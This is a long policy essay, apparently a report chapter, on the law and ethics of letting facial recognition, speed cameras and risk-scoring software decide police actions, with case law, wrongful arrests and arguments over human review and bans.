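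The comparison with an anonymous caller is also weak, because a caller usually names someone for a reason, such as having seen him with stolen goods, while the software selects a person only because he looks like the offender. Telling officers to compare the faces more carefully therefore won't help much. Police need to require another kind of evidence before an arrest, such as phone records or proof that the suspect was in the area.

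Researchers could test the police view by comparing forces that use the same software but have different rules on what evidence officers need before an arrest. If procedure is the main cause of wrongful arrests, forces that require independent evidence should make far fewer of them per thousand matches they act on. They may also solve fewer crimes, because some correct matches will have no other evidence to support them.

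## What the law lets a machine result decide

Laws on automated police decisions range from a duty to inform the person affected to an outright ban. Between those extremes, a law may require review by one or two people, or evidence from another source. For some measuring devices, legislators trust the reading itself under certain conditions.

### Speed cameras and breath testers

In Britain, an officer can arrest a driver if a roadside breath test gives him reasonable grounds to suspect that she is over the limit. At the police station she blows twice into a larger machine, and the court uses the lower reading. Driving over the limit is itself the offence, so prosecutors don't have to show that she drove badly. The court must also assume that her alcohol level while driving was at least as high as when she gave the sample, unless she proves that she drank after driving.

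On most British roads, a court can't convict a driver of speeding solely because one witness, even a police officer, thought she was going too fast, but a reading from an approved camera is enough. The reading doesn't show who was driving, so police write to the car's registered keeper, who must name the driver.

These devices need type approval, which means that testers check a model against a specification and a minister then approves it for use as evidence. Approval does not show that every unit works, so British police station breath machines also measure a gas with a known alcohol content before and after the driver's samples. This check could expose a calibration error like those in Massachusetts, if the gas itself is correct. Type approval helps less with faults outside the device, such as the delay between English speed cameras and the motorway signs.

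A driver can refuse a fixed penalty and plead not guilty in court. If prosecutors want to rely on the camera's record and a signed certificate, they must send her copies at least seven days before the hearing, and she can ask for the person who signed to attend. In *Cracknell v Willis* (1987), the House of Lords held that a driver may dispute an approved breath machine's reading using any relevant evidence, including how little she drank. If the magistrates convict her, she can appeal to the Crown Court, which hears the case afresh.

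Until 2015, a driver whose lower breath reading was no more than 50 micrograms (the limit is 35) could replace it with a blood or urine sample. Parliament abolished this useful safeguard, so a driver just over the limit usually has no measurement by another method to compare with the machine's.

### Automated decisions with notice

British police used to need specific legal authority before a computer alone could take a significant decision about someone. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this rule, and the change took full effect on 5 February 2026. Under the amended *Data Protection Act 2018*, a decision is significant if it has an adverse legal effect on a person or a similarly serious adverse effect. Police can now automate significant decisions that don't use sensitive data, but they must tell the person, let her respond and contest the decision, and have a human intervene if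 she asks.

They can skip all those steps if following them would, for example, prejudice an investigation. In that case a person must reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable". Suppose a program uses number plate and arrest records to choose cars for officers to stop, and telling the owners would reveal an investigation. If the choice counts as a significant decision, someone at the force must reconsider it. But officers may already have stopped the car by then, and the driver may never learn that a program chose it.

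With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations on which decisions count as significant and which safeguards police must offer. The ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), the data protection regulator's guide for law enforcement, says the Act permits automated decisions in more circumstances. When the regulator updated the guide in June 2026, its detailed advice on automated decisions was still a draft.

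### Review by a person

Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive (2016) requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. EU or national law can authorise exceptions, but any law that does so must at least give the person a right to human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as face templates, need further safeguards, and the article bans profiling that uses such data to discriminate.

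Britain kept a similar rule for sensitive data. A face match that identifies someone can't be the only basis for a significant decision unless they have given explicit consent or the law requires or authorises the decision. The rule doesn't specify whether general police powers are enough to authorise such a decision.

Both laws depend on how much a person has to do before a decision stops being automated. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question in the *SCHUFA* case (2023), about a German company that scores people's ability to repay debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the company could say it had decided nothing, while the lender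 could not explain how the score was produced.

In *SCHUFA*, the court interpreted the EU's general data protection law, which doesn't cover police work that falls under the Directive. But Article 11 of the Directive uses similar wording, so a court could apply the same reasoning to a police risk score. In Spain, officers left VioGén's score unchanged in about 95% of cases. A woman with a low score could argue that the program had in effect decided how much protection she got, but she would have to show that officers relied heavily on the score.

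British courts don't have to follow *SCHUFA*. The British test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement". The Act requires only that anyone applying this test consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement are meaningful.

The Home Office says in its factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition*, that facial recognition "is not automated decision making", because officers and operators always decide what to do with a match. If that is correct, the British safeguards for automated decisions do not apply to face matches. The description is reasonable when an officer speaks to the person and checks her identity, but much less convincing when an officer approves every match in a second or two. The safeguards could therefore apply to one officer's decisions and not to another's, even if both use the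 same software.

Western Australia's rule, which is a police policy and not a statute, is more direct. Under it, a live alert alone gives officers no grounds to arrest anyone or use any other police power, according to Eurasia Review. Officers must confirm the match first. If a court has already issued a warrant for the person on the watchlist, they mainly need to establish that they have found the right person, which an identity document can do.

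### Review by two people

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. One of them can be the person operating the system.

The article doesn't explicitly require police to hide the first reviewer's answer from the second, although reviewers who know an earlier answer tend to follow it.

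EU or national lawmakers can exempt systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the rule if they consider a second reviewer disproportionate. A government might make that argument for live cameras, where the person is walking away. It would be harder to make for a search of stored images, where investigators can usually wait for a second review.

Article 14(5) does not apply yet. It belongs to the rules for "high-risk" systems, which were due to take effect in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the amendment that postponed them. The rules will now take effect for police face recognition on 2 December 2027.

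### Evidence that does not come from the software

The AI Act also bars police from relying solely on a biometric identification system's output to make a decision with an adverse legal effect. Article 5 applies this rule to live systems and Article 26(10) to searches after the event. Neither article specifies what else police need, so an officer's own comparison of the photographs might be enough.

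Detroit's rules are more specific. They come from the 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom the city's police had arrested after a wrong face recognition match and a photo lineup. Detectives can't hold a lineup based only on a face recognition lead. If they have other grounds for a lineup and the witness picks the suspect, the lead and the witness's choice together aren't enough for an arrest warrant. Detectives must also document independent, reliable evidence, and a supervisor must review the warrant request.

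In Williams's case, the first rule would have prevented the lineup unless detectives had evidence besides the match. The second would have stopped them from treating the security contractor's choice as confirmation. A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years. After that, Detroit's police could in principle relax the rules. The city also agreed to audit cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

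Indiana made part of this protection law in 2026. If police used face recognition to identify a suspect, they can't hold a lineup unless other evidence supports a belief that he committed the crime. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* quotes the law and lists nine people, including Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a witness picked them from such a lineup. According to the paper, a law of this kind might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests, and no federal law covers the issue.

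A face recognition search of surveillance video returned an old booking photograph of Porcha Woodruff. Detroit police put an older picture of her, from a driving licence, into a lineup, although a newer one existed, and the victim chose it. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit did not mention pregnancy. Under Indiana's law, police could not have shown the victim her picture if they had nothing but the match.

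The Indiana passage is narrower than Detroit's settlement because it covers lineups and does not mention arrests. It also calls for "other evidence" without requiring that evidence to be strong. Police might argue that living near the scene is enough, although thousands of innocent people may also live there. The American Psychological Association similarly advises that police should have evidence-based grounds to suspect someone of the particular crime before putting him in a lineup, whether or not software found him.

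Eurasia Review proposes testing any such rule by removing the software's suggestion from the case file and seeing what still connects the person to the crime. In Williams's case, the test would also require removing the contractor's choice.

### Bans and permission in advance

Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for three purposes:

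- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

National law must also permit the use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. In an emergency, police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. If the application is rejected, they must stop and delete the results. Routine patrols with a watchlist of 18,000 people, as in London, would be hard to justify under these exceptions.

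The Act treats crime prediction less consistently. It bans software that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will offend. Police may still use software to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Brunel University law lecturer Gikay (2026) points out that software predicting where crime will happen is neither banned nor high-risk unless it profiles individuals. Residents of a predicted hotspot therefore get less protection from the Act than someone with a personal risk score, although both may attract extra police attention. Gikay also notes that the Act's ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools but not policing, where such systems count as high-risk.

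Article 26(10) will require police to get approval from a judge or a suitable administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours, when they search stored images for a particular suspect or convicted person. They will not need approval when they use the software to make an initial identification of a possible suspect, if objective facts link the search to the crime. A detective with a clear picture of an unknown robber would usually qualify for that exception, even though this is the kind of search that led police to Williams.

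For those searches, the article will still require police to record each use in the case file and ban decisions based solely on the output. Police must also report their use each year to the authorities that supervise them. These duties, like the two-person rule, start in December 2027.

### British rulings on live facial recognition

Britain has no statute specifically on facial recognition, so the courts have applied human rights, data protection and equality law. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled on South Wales Police's early use of live cameras, which had scanned crowds that included Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner. The court accepted that the scans were proportionate but found that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, that its data protection assessment was inadequate, and that it had not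 done enough to find out whether the software was biased.

The last finding rests on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their work affects different groups. The force pointed out that a person checked each match. The judges replied that people also make mistakes when they identify faces, and that the force still had to find out about the software. The supplier withheld its training data for commercial reasons, but that did not excuse the force either.

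The court did not find that the software was biased. The duty also does not set a maximum error rate. A force can comply by testing properly and taking the results seriously, even if it then uses a system with some remaining differences between groups.

In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's September 2024 policy on facial recognition cameras. The cameras had matched Thompson to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist, and officers threatened to arrest Thompson when he declined to give fingerprints. He and Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that the policy let officers use the cameras across much of London, including at protests, with too few constraints.

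The policy allows live recognition at hotspots for crime or missing people, at protected events and sites, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. The judges found that these limits, along with rules on watchlists and approval by senior officers, were enough to prevent arbitrary use. They rejected the argument that the phrase "operational experience" let officers choose hotspots on a hunch, because in context it meant the force's collective experience, used alongside crime data.

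The ruling doesn't settle how accurate the cameras must be, or how much an officer needs besides an alert. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the equality duty, and the court said it was not judging the merits of the technology. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the decision was set to go to appeal.

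### The promised British law

The government published its plans on 4 November 2026, after a consultation that drew 13,845 responses. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies, and a single independent oversight body. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police technology will need independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. In extreme cases, the new oversight body could seek an injunction to stop a force using the technology.

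Police would also have to believe that wanted people "could be present" in an area before using facial recognition there. That is nearly always true of a busy shopping street, so the protection will depend on how much intelligence the law requires police to have. The announcement sets no rule on the evidence police need before arresting someone after a match.

In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but listed several gaps. He asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which in a code of practice, how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. On 17 November he was still waiting for the government to introduce the Police Reform Bill in Parliament.

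Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice offer little legal accountability when police break them, and wants the government to halt the expansion until stronger safeguards exist. Gikay prefers to put general principles in an Act and the details in regulations and codes, which ministers can update as the technology changes. He argues that human rights law allows this arrangement if the rules are accessible, foreseeable and enforceable. He also wants someone outside the police to authorise certain deployments, which would bring Britain closer to the EU's approach.

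The plans could also widen the use of the cameras. Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* reports that the government intends to use live recognition for "general immigration enforcement". The government says decisions about whether a use is proportionate should consider the seriousness of a crime, the scale of the deployment and its effect on people's rights.

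### Whether police follow the rules

A rule on paper doesn't show what officers do, and each kind of safeguard needs a different record to check it.

| Safeguard | Records that would show whether police follow it |
|---|---|
| Notice | Notices sent, and decisions where police relied on an exemption |
| Review by one person | How often reviewers reject known wrong matches |
| Review by two people | Each reviewer's answer, logged before they confer |
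| Independent evidence | The date and source of each piece of evidence before a lineup or warrant |
| Ban or prior permission | A log of every search or deployment, matched to its authorisation |

Few of these records are public. Western Australia publishes total alerts and arrests, but these don't show what officers knew before each stop. In England and Wales, most forces could not show that they had carried out even the required audits of their database searches.

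Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that the ICO made 107 recommendations after auditing five forces. That number suggests widespread weaknesses, but it doesn't show how many are as minor as a missing signature and how many could lead to a wrongful arrest.

The arrest of Alvi Choudhury shows why following a review rule may not be enough. Thames Valley Police said its officers had visually assessed the match themselves before Hampshire police arrested him. The force later acknowledged in writing that bias in the technology may have contributed to the arrest, and Choudhury is claiming damages from both forces. If the officers did compare the pictures, they followed the rule on human review and still accepted the wrong man. A rule like Detroit's would have required them to find other evidence connecting him to the burglary.

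## Arguments for and against giving these systems decisive authority

Police who use facial recognition generally say that its results are leads and that officers make the decisions. Courts, however, already convict speeding drivers on a camera's reading. Legal scholars disagree about whether software should have more authority than this or less, and their arguments support four main positions:

- Software should never have decisive authority over a person's liberty, so an alert alone should not be enough to arrest or detain anyone.
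- Software should only advise, and a person should review each result before police act on it.
- Software may decide narrow questions if testers can measure how often it is right, such as whether a car was speeding.
- Police should not use a system at all if nobody can verify either the software or the people who check its results.

One person can hold several of these views. For example, she might let cameras issue fines automatically, require other evidence before an arrest, and ban software marketed as recognising suspicious behaviour.

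### Whether people have a right to a human decision

Human decision-makers get tired, disagree with one another and can be prejudiced. Software works faster and normally gives the same answer to the same input. If it also makes fewer mistakes, requiring a human to decide may lead to worse decisions.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, points out that US courts accept a process that keeps the risk of error low enough across many cases, without promising anyone a correct decision. He expects machines to make fewer errors than most people when decisions are frequent and there is plenty of past data. He concludes that a concern for accuracy is a reason to build better machines but can't justify a general right to a human decision.

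One of Huq's examples is a study of domestic violence defendants by Berk, Sorenson and Barnes. They estimated that if software chose whom to release before trial, the share of released defendants who offended again could fall from 20% to 10%. But a court can also lower that share by releasing fewer people, so the figure means little unless we also know how many would stay in jail. In Huq's other example, which is unrelated to crime, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure in 2018 and stopped using a program that predicted which water pipes were defective. The people who took over choosing the pipes found far fewer defective ones.

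*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) objects to arguments that infer from human failings that machines would do better. It argues that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq largely accepts this. He would not use machines for morally charged judgements, or where there is no measurable outcome to predict.

Those limits exclude much of police work. Software could decide whether a car was travelling at 60 mph, and perhaps whether two photographs show the same man. But whether officers should arrest him also depends on what he has done, whether he is dangerous and whether a summons would be enough. So even on Huq's view, a program might answer one of the questions involved in an arrest without deciding whether to make it.

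An error count also doesn't measure how errors are distributed among people. Suppose 1,000 officers each get 2% of their decisions wrong, and a program that replaces them gets 1% wrong. The program halves the number of mistakes, but if it confuses a particular woman with someone on a watchlist, every police force that uses it may stop her. Without the program, the next officer she met might have noticed the difference.

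Defenders of the program have two good replies. First, officers' errors also follow patterns, because officers who share a stereotype tend to stop the same kinds of people. Second, engineers can correct a software fault everywhere with one update, which is faster than retraining 1,000 officers. But somebody has to find the fault first, which took at least seven years in the case of the Danish phone records.

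Huq proposes "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court, instead of a right to a human decision. A risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people it rates at 20% risk go on to offend. Huq uses the phrase more broadly, to include due process, privacy and equality. On equality, he notes that designers can't equalise every common measure of false positives between groups at once. They have to choose one, and the choice is partly political.

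Several later writers share Huq's doubts. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the law professor Cary Coglianese suggests that the public may eventually prefer decisions by machines. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the European version of the right "has failed on all counts", from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity. He wants the law to protect people's agency with more than a human in the loop. Shany (2023) describes how supporters of new human rights have justified them with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. If rights gain acceptance this way, the right to a human decision may not need a single philosophical foundation.

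### Narrow decisions and the value of inefficient enforcement

The argument for letting a speed camera decide is roughly this:

1. Testers can compare the camera's readings with a car's true speed.
2. Legislators have set the speed limit, so the supplier does not decide what counts as an offence.
3. A wrong fine does limited harm, and the state can pay it back.
4. A reading should therefore be enough for a fine, as long as the driver can challenge it.

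The English motorway cameras show a weakness in this argument, because they could measure speed correctly and still enforce the wrong limit. But the authorities could at least cancel the fines once they knew about the delay. Hartzog and colleagues describe traffic camera failures as annoying to an innocent person, "but not catastrophic".

Their main objection to automated enforcement is that it makes existing laws much harsher without anyone voting to change them, and this would apply even if cameras never made a mistake. They divide law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. Each stage has traditionally taken up officers' time, and legislators wrote many laws assuming that police would catch only some offenders. Automation saves most of that time. In their speeding experiment, a typical driver could have received over 500 tickets for a one-hour trip on a route where there were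 never more than two police cars.

Hartzog and colleagues conclude that police who automate one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep some inefficiency and human judgement at another. Designers can't foresee every reason for breaking a rule, such as the need to drive an injured person to hospital. They also argue that societies need some room for disobedience, because people have sometimes had to break unjust laws to change them.

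Each morning, a red-light camera program in Modesto, California, presented about 40 possible violations to a police officer, Steve Silva, who rejected about 20% of them. Some pictures were too poor to identify the driver, and in others a large vehicle hid the line. The work took him a few hours a day. If that means three hours, he spent about four and a half minutes on each case. Iowa City went further and drafted an ordinance that allowed such cameras only if an officer saw the offence and issued the ticket on the spot.

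One objection to giving officers discretion is that they can choose which drivers to let off. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Elizabeth Joh, a legal scholar. She argued in 2007 that widespread automated traffic enforcement could change policing dramatically, because officers often use traffic stops as a pretext to look for evidence of other crimes. A camera that tickets everyone over the limit doesn't give officers that opportunity.

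Legislators could also allow only one ticket per journey and publish the tolerance that every camera applies, which is a fairer remedy for 500 tickets than leaving enforcement to luck. These rules would not help with unforeseen circumstances, but an appeal to a human would, if drivers know about it and have time to use it. For minor fines, I think automatic detection with a published tolerance and an appeal is better than either perfect enforcement or an officer's unrecorded discretion.

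*Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) extends the worry about efficiency to more serious offences. A filtered dragnet starts with the details of a crime and searches many people's data for a match, as police do when they run a face from a crime video through a database. Designers can make it withhold a person's name until that person is very likely to be guilty. The article argues that such searches endanger society "precisely because they detect crime too well". Few people would object if police solved more robberies, but better accuracy also makes selective enforcement a bigger problem. If software could prove that nearly everyone had committed some minor offence, officials could choose whom to pursue from almost the whole population.

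### A two-minute check compared with a night in custody

What police do after an alert can matter far more than how often the system is wrong. For false alerts, a simple calculation is

expected harm = innocent people screened × false alert rate × average harm per false alert

Suppose a system screens a million innocent people and wrongly flags one in 10,000. In one city, an officer spends two minutes checking each flagged person's identity. In another, police detain each flagged person for 20 hours.

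| | Two-minute check | 20-hour detention |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 100 | 100 |
| Total time lost | 3 hours 20 minutes | 2,000 hours |
| Average loss per person screened | 0.012 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

At the same error rate, detention takes up 600 times as much time as the identity checks. To reduce the total time to that of the identity checks, the second city would need a false alert rate of one in 6 million. By the rule of three, testers would need 18 million trials without a false alert to support that rate, compared with 30,000 for a rate of one in 10,000.

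The second city also gets little in return. Officers who check identity first can still arrest the people who really are wanted, so both cities catch nearly the same offenders. The exceptions are those who run away or show convincing false papers.

A hundred people lose 20 hours each to mistaken detention, and the other 999,900 lose nothing. Averaged over all one million people, the loss is 7.2 seconds each, which makes detention sound trivial. If the errors happen because the people detained resemble someone else, some of them may be detained again the following month.

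Time is also a poor measure of harm. Angela Lipps's case ended 163 days after her arrest, which is as long as about 117,000 two-minute checks. Few people would consider the two equally bad, because a person in jail can lose her job or home, while answering two questions only delays someone. Vagle adds in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that Lipps left jail in a North Dakota winter in the summer clothes she had been arrested in.

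The two-minute figure is an assumption. If one check in 1,000 wrongly led to a 20-hour detention, the average loss per check would rise from 2 minutes to 3.2. A false alert about a weapon can be worse, because officers may arrive with guns drawn. The calculation should include what police might do after an alert as well as what policy requires.

Some critics would reject this kind of calculation even if it included everything. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights on the basis of a utilitarian forecast that they would be better off. The best reply is that every system of arrest trades innocent people's liberty against public safety, since police may arrest on suspicion and some suspects are innocent. But this doesn't justify arresting people before making an easy check that would clear most of them.

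The argument against giving these systems decisive authority over people's liberty can rest on three modest assumptions. Every screening system wrongly flags somebody. Nobody can give back time spent in custody, although a court can award money for it. Police can usually look for other evidence before an arrest. If these assumptions hold, an alert alone should not be enough to justify an arrest.

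If police worry that a wanted man will leave while they investigate, an officer can stop him briefly and ask who he is. This is a much smaller intrusion than an arrest and may produce the evidence the officer needs. If a court has already issued a warrant, only his identity remains in question. The case for acting immediately is stronger when a system reports a gun. Police may have to respond at once, but they can still treat the alert as a reason to look at the person and not as proof that he is armed.

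The line between reversible and irreversible harm is not always clear. A driver can get her fine back only if someone discovers the error, and a refund doesn't restore a job she lost along with her licence. A penalty is reversible in practice only if the authorities keep enough evidence to recheck it. In Massachusetts, for example, no breath samples were left to retest.

### Reasons and the chance to answer

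Someone who faces a penalty normally expects to learn why and to have a chance to reply. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) argues that automation weakens both protections. People often don't get a meaningful explanation of what the computer decided, and the officials who hear their appeals tend to assume the computer was right. Programmers also change legal rules when they turn them into code, without the public debate a new rule would normally require. The 52 versions of a speed limit in the West Point experiment show how easily this can happen.

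Citron also found a flaw in how US courts decide how much procedure a person should get. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges weigh the person's interest and the value of an extra safeguard against its cost to the government. Suppose an expert review of a speed camera's code would cost $200,000 and a wrong fine costs a driver $200. A judge who considers one driver at a time would never order the review, even if the same fault affected 10,000 drivers and the wrong fines totaled $2 million, ten times the cost of the review.

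Her remedy borrows from inquisitorial legal systems, in which officials investigate cases themselves instead of relying on the two sides to do so. Someone would test the software for errors even if no defendant had complained. Citron and Pasquale (2014) similarly argue in *The Scored Society* that regulators should test scoring systems and that people should have meaningful opportunities to challenge their scores.

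Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that recent American proposals focus too much on checking systems in advance, and that individuals should also have a right to contest decisions. The two approaches catch different errors. A regulator might discover that every camera of one model is ten seconds late, but would not know that a particular driver had sold her car the week before. The driver could point out the sale, but she can't see the data from other cameras that would reveal the timing fault.

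Challenging an automated decision requires records. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes benefits systems that cut off people's payments without explanation and kept no audit trail that would show why. In policing, the equivalent would be a facial recognition search that never appears in the case file.

Huq doubts that people have an interest in taking part in a decision for its own sake. He thinks that American defendants' right to choose their own lawyer, for instance, protects their choice of representative more than their personal involvement. He notes that human minds are opaque too, so an officer's stated reasons may not be the real ones.

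Both points weaken the claim that only a human can treat a suspect fairly. But they don't affect the more practical reason for hearing from suspects, which is that they may know something that would clear them. Lipps, for example, could have pointed detectives to her bank records.

When people can contest a decision matters more than whether a human made it. A driver who contests a fine by post loses little while she waits, but a hearing after three months in jail may come too late, even if it is fair. The more harm police do immediately after an alert, the earlier the suspect needs a chance to answer.

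### Whether human review makes advice safe

British police chiefs and the Home Office defend facial recognition mainly by pointing to human review. Their case can be put this way:

1. The software finds offenders and missing people whom officers would otherwise overlook.
2. It sometimes picks the wrong person, but a trained reviewer can recognise most of these errors.
3. Police act only after a person has made the decision.
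4. Police therefore get the benefits while the software's errors do little harm.

The benefits of these systems are real but hard to measure. The claim that human reviewers will catch the systems' errors is weaker, because in experiments people often missed wrong matches and followed the machine's answer.

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks policies requiring human review can do more harm than good. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. He says the policies still make flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the damage.

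In 2020 Detroit's police chief, James Craig, said that facial recognition used by itself would misidentify people about 96% of the time. He defended the system on the grounds that department policy did not allow detectives to rely on it alone. The figure was his estimate, not a test result, and it probably reflected searches for people who were not in the database as well as the algorithm's quality. A police chief could hardly have admitted to such a figure and kept the software without the promise of human review.

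An imperfect reviewer is better than none if a city would use the system either way, but that doesn't answer Green if the city would approve the system only with a reviewer. Suppose the system would cause 100 wrongful stops a year and a reviewer would prevent 60 of them. If the city would otherwise have rejected the system, adding the reviewer made the remaining 40 possible. Whether the system is worth those 40 stops depends on how many offenders it catches, which the city can't learn from the presence of a reviewer.

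Working conditions also determine what a reviewer can do. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a Nevada plan to use generative AI in unemployment benefit rulings and cut the time for each from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agrees with the software's recommendation signs it, but one who disagrees has to revise the document, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. An investigation could reveal faults in the software, but it also makes disagreeing more trouble than agreeing. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green makes the same point about reviewers of automated decisions in general, who have many cases and little time.

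Huq describes how an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, who lost her chance of federal housing assistance. One person looked into the result, found the mistake and corrected it. Silva's few hours a day in Modesto are another example of review with enough time to work. A police officer who glances at two photographs while a crowd walks past does not have that time, although a policy might describe all three as human oversight.

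Officers may also get worse at reviewing the software's decisions. *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* considers how police could lose skills as machines take over their tasks. If officers rarely have to judge a situation without software, they will have less experience to rely on when the software is wrong.

Green would replace the reliance on individual reviewers with oversight of the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would then have to approve the plan through a democratic process before the agency could adopt it. For facial recognition, a police force might have to test its operators with planted wrong matches and publish how many they rejected. A vote alone would not protect a minority who bore most of the errors, so the evidence would need to show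 results for each group.

### Who answers for a wrong alert

Human review also gives people someone to blame for errors. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined accidents involving complex automated systems and their media coverage. She found that responsibility could fall on a person who had only limited control over what happened. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

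Software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, for example, but US regulations make the pilots legally responsible throughout, as Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains. An *Observer* column that John Naughton republished on his blog, Memex, applies Elish's idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France jet and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

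A facial recognition operator can be in the same position. Suppose she accepts a false match after looking at it for three seconds. Her managers chose the threshold, drew up the watchlist and decided how many alerts she would handle in an hour. If the force disciplines her and changes nothing else, the next operator will probably make the same mistake.

But people who act on a machine's result are sometimes rightly blamed. A detective who has weeks to investigate and applies for a warrant without checking where the suspect was has made a serious mistake. To distinguish a scapegoat from someone at fault, an inquiry could ask how much time the person had, what information was available and whether they would have got into trouble for rejecting the machine's result. By these tests, much of the blame in this case belongs to the detective, while most of the blame in the earlier case belongs to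 the force.

One argument for full automation is that a nominal reviewer makes responsibility less clear without adding much protection. If a camera issues fines without an officer's approval, nobody can pretend that an officer made the decision. Legislators could then make the public authority automatically liable for every wrong fine, which would give it a strong reason to test the camera. This works for fines because money can repair most of the harm, provided that the authority looks for the people affected and doesn't wait for them to claim. The argument is poor for automatic detention, because liability begins only after someone has lost their freedom.

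Blame can be too narrow in another way. Joh (2022), in *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing*, argues that critics usually focus on flaws in the technology, and so propose to fix or ban it. Chicago's gunshot sensors also changed how officers behaved. If officers treat a neighbourhood as dangerous because it produces many alerts, neither the supplier nor an officer who answered one alert is solely responsible for the searches that follow.

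### When police should not use a system at all

The argument for a ban is that some systems' errors can't be measured. For example, no fact determines whether someone was suspicious, so testers can't measure the errors of a program that claims to detect suspicious behaviour, or how well a reviewing officer corrects them. The police force then has no grounds for saying that the program does more good than harm, and should not use its powers over people based on the program's output.

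Defenders can answer that officers already act on hunches nobody has tested, and that banning the program leaves those hunches in place. This is a fair point, since it would be inconsistent to demand perfect evidence from software and none from police. But an officer can act on her hunches about only a few people in a day, while the program can apply its equivalent of a hunch to everyone who passes a camera. A lawyer can also ask the officer in court what she saw, whereas the program may provide only a score.

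Lack of proof is also a weaker reason to withdraw a system used to help people. Spain's VioGén scores influence how much protection police give women who report domestic violence. A wrong score can be fatal, but so can a decision made without a score, and police have to divide their resources somehow. If a high score only adds protection, people can reasonably accept weaker evidence for it than for a score that justifies detaining someone. This reasoning does not support using a low score to take protection away.

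Green calls for a ban on police facial recognition. The argument about unverifiable systems only weakly supports one, because laboratories can measure the software's errors and police can test their reviewers with planted wrong matches. Many forces have not done this, which is a good reason to suspend a system until they do. A permanent ban needs a different justification, such as the objection that even a system that was always right would give police too much power.

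For some of the disputed systems, a trial could settle whether verification is possible. The force would run the software without showing its alerts to patrol officers, and researchers would later compare the alerts with what happened. Plainfield's officers came close to this by accident when they ignored their crime predictions, which let journalists count how many were correct. Such a trial would still intrude on people's privacy, and it couldn't verify alerts when there is no fact to check them against. After a year of alerts about suspicious behaviour, researchers would know how many of the people flagged had gone on to commit a recorded crime nearby, but not how many of the rest had deserved suspicion.
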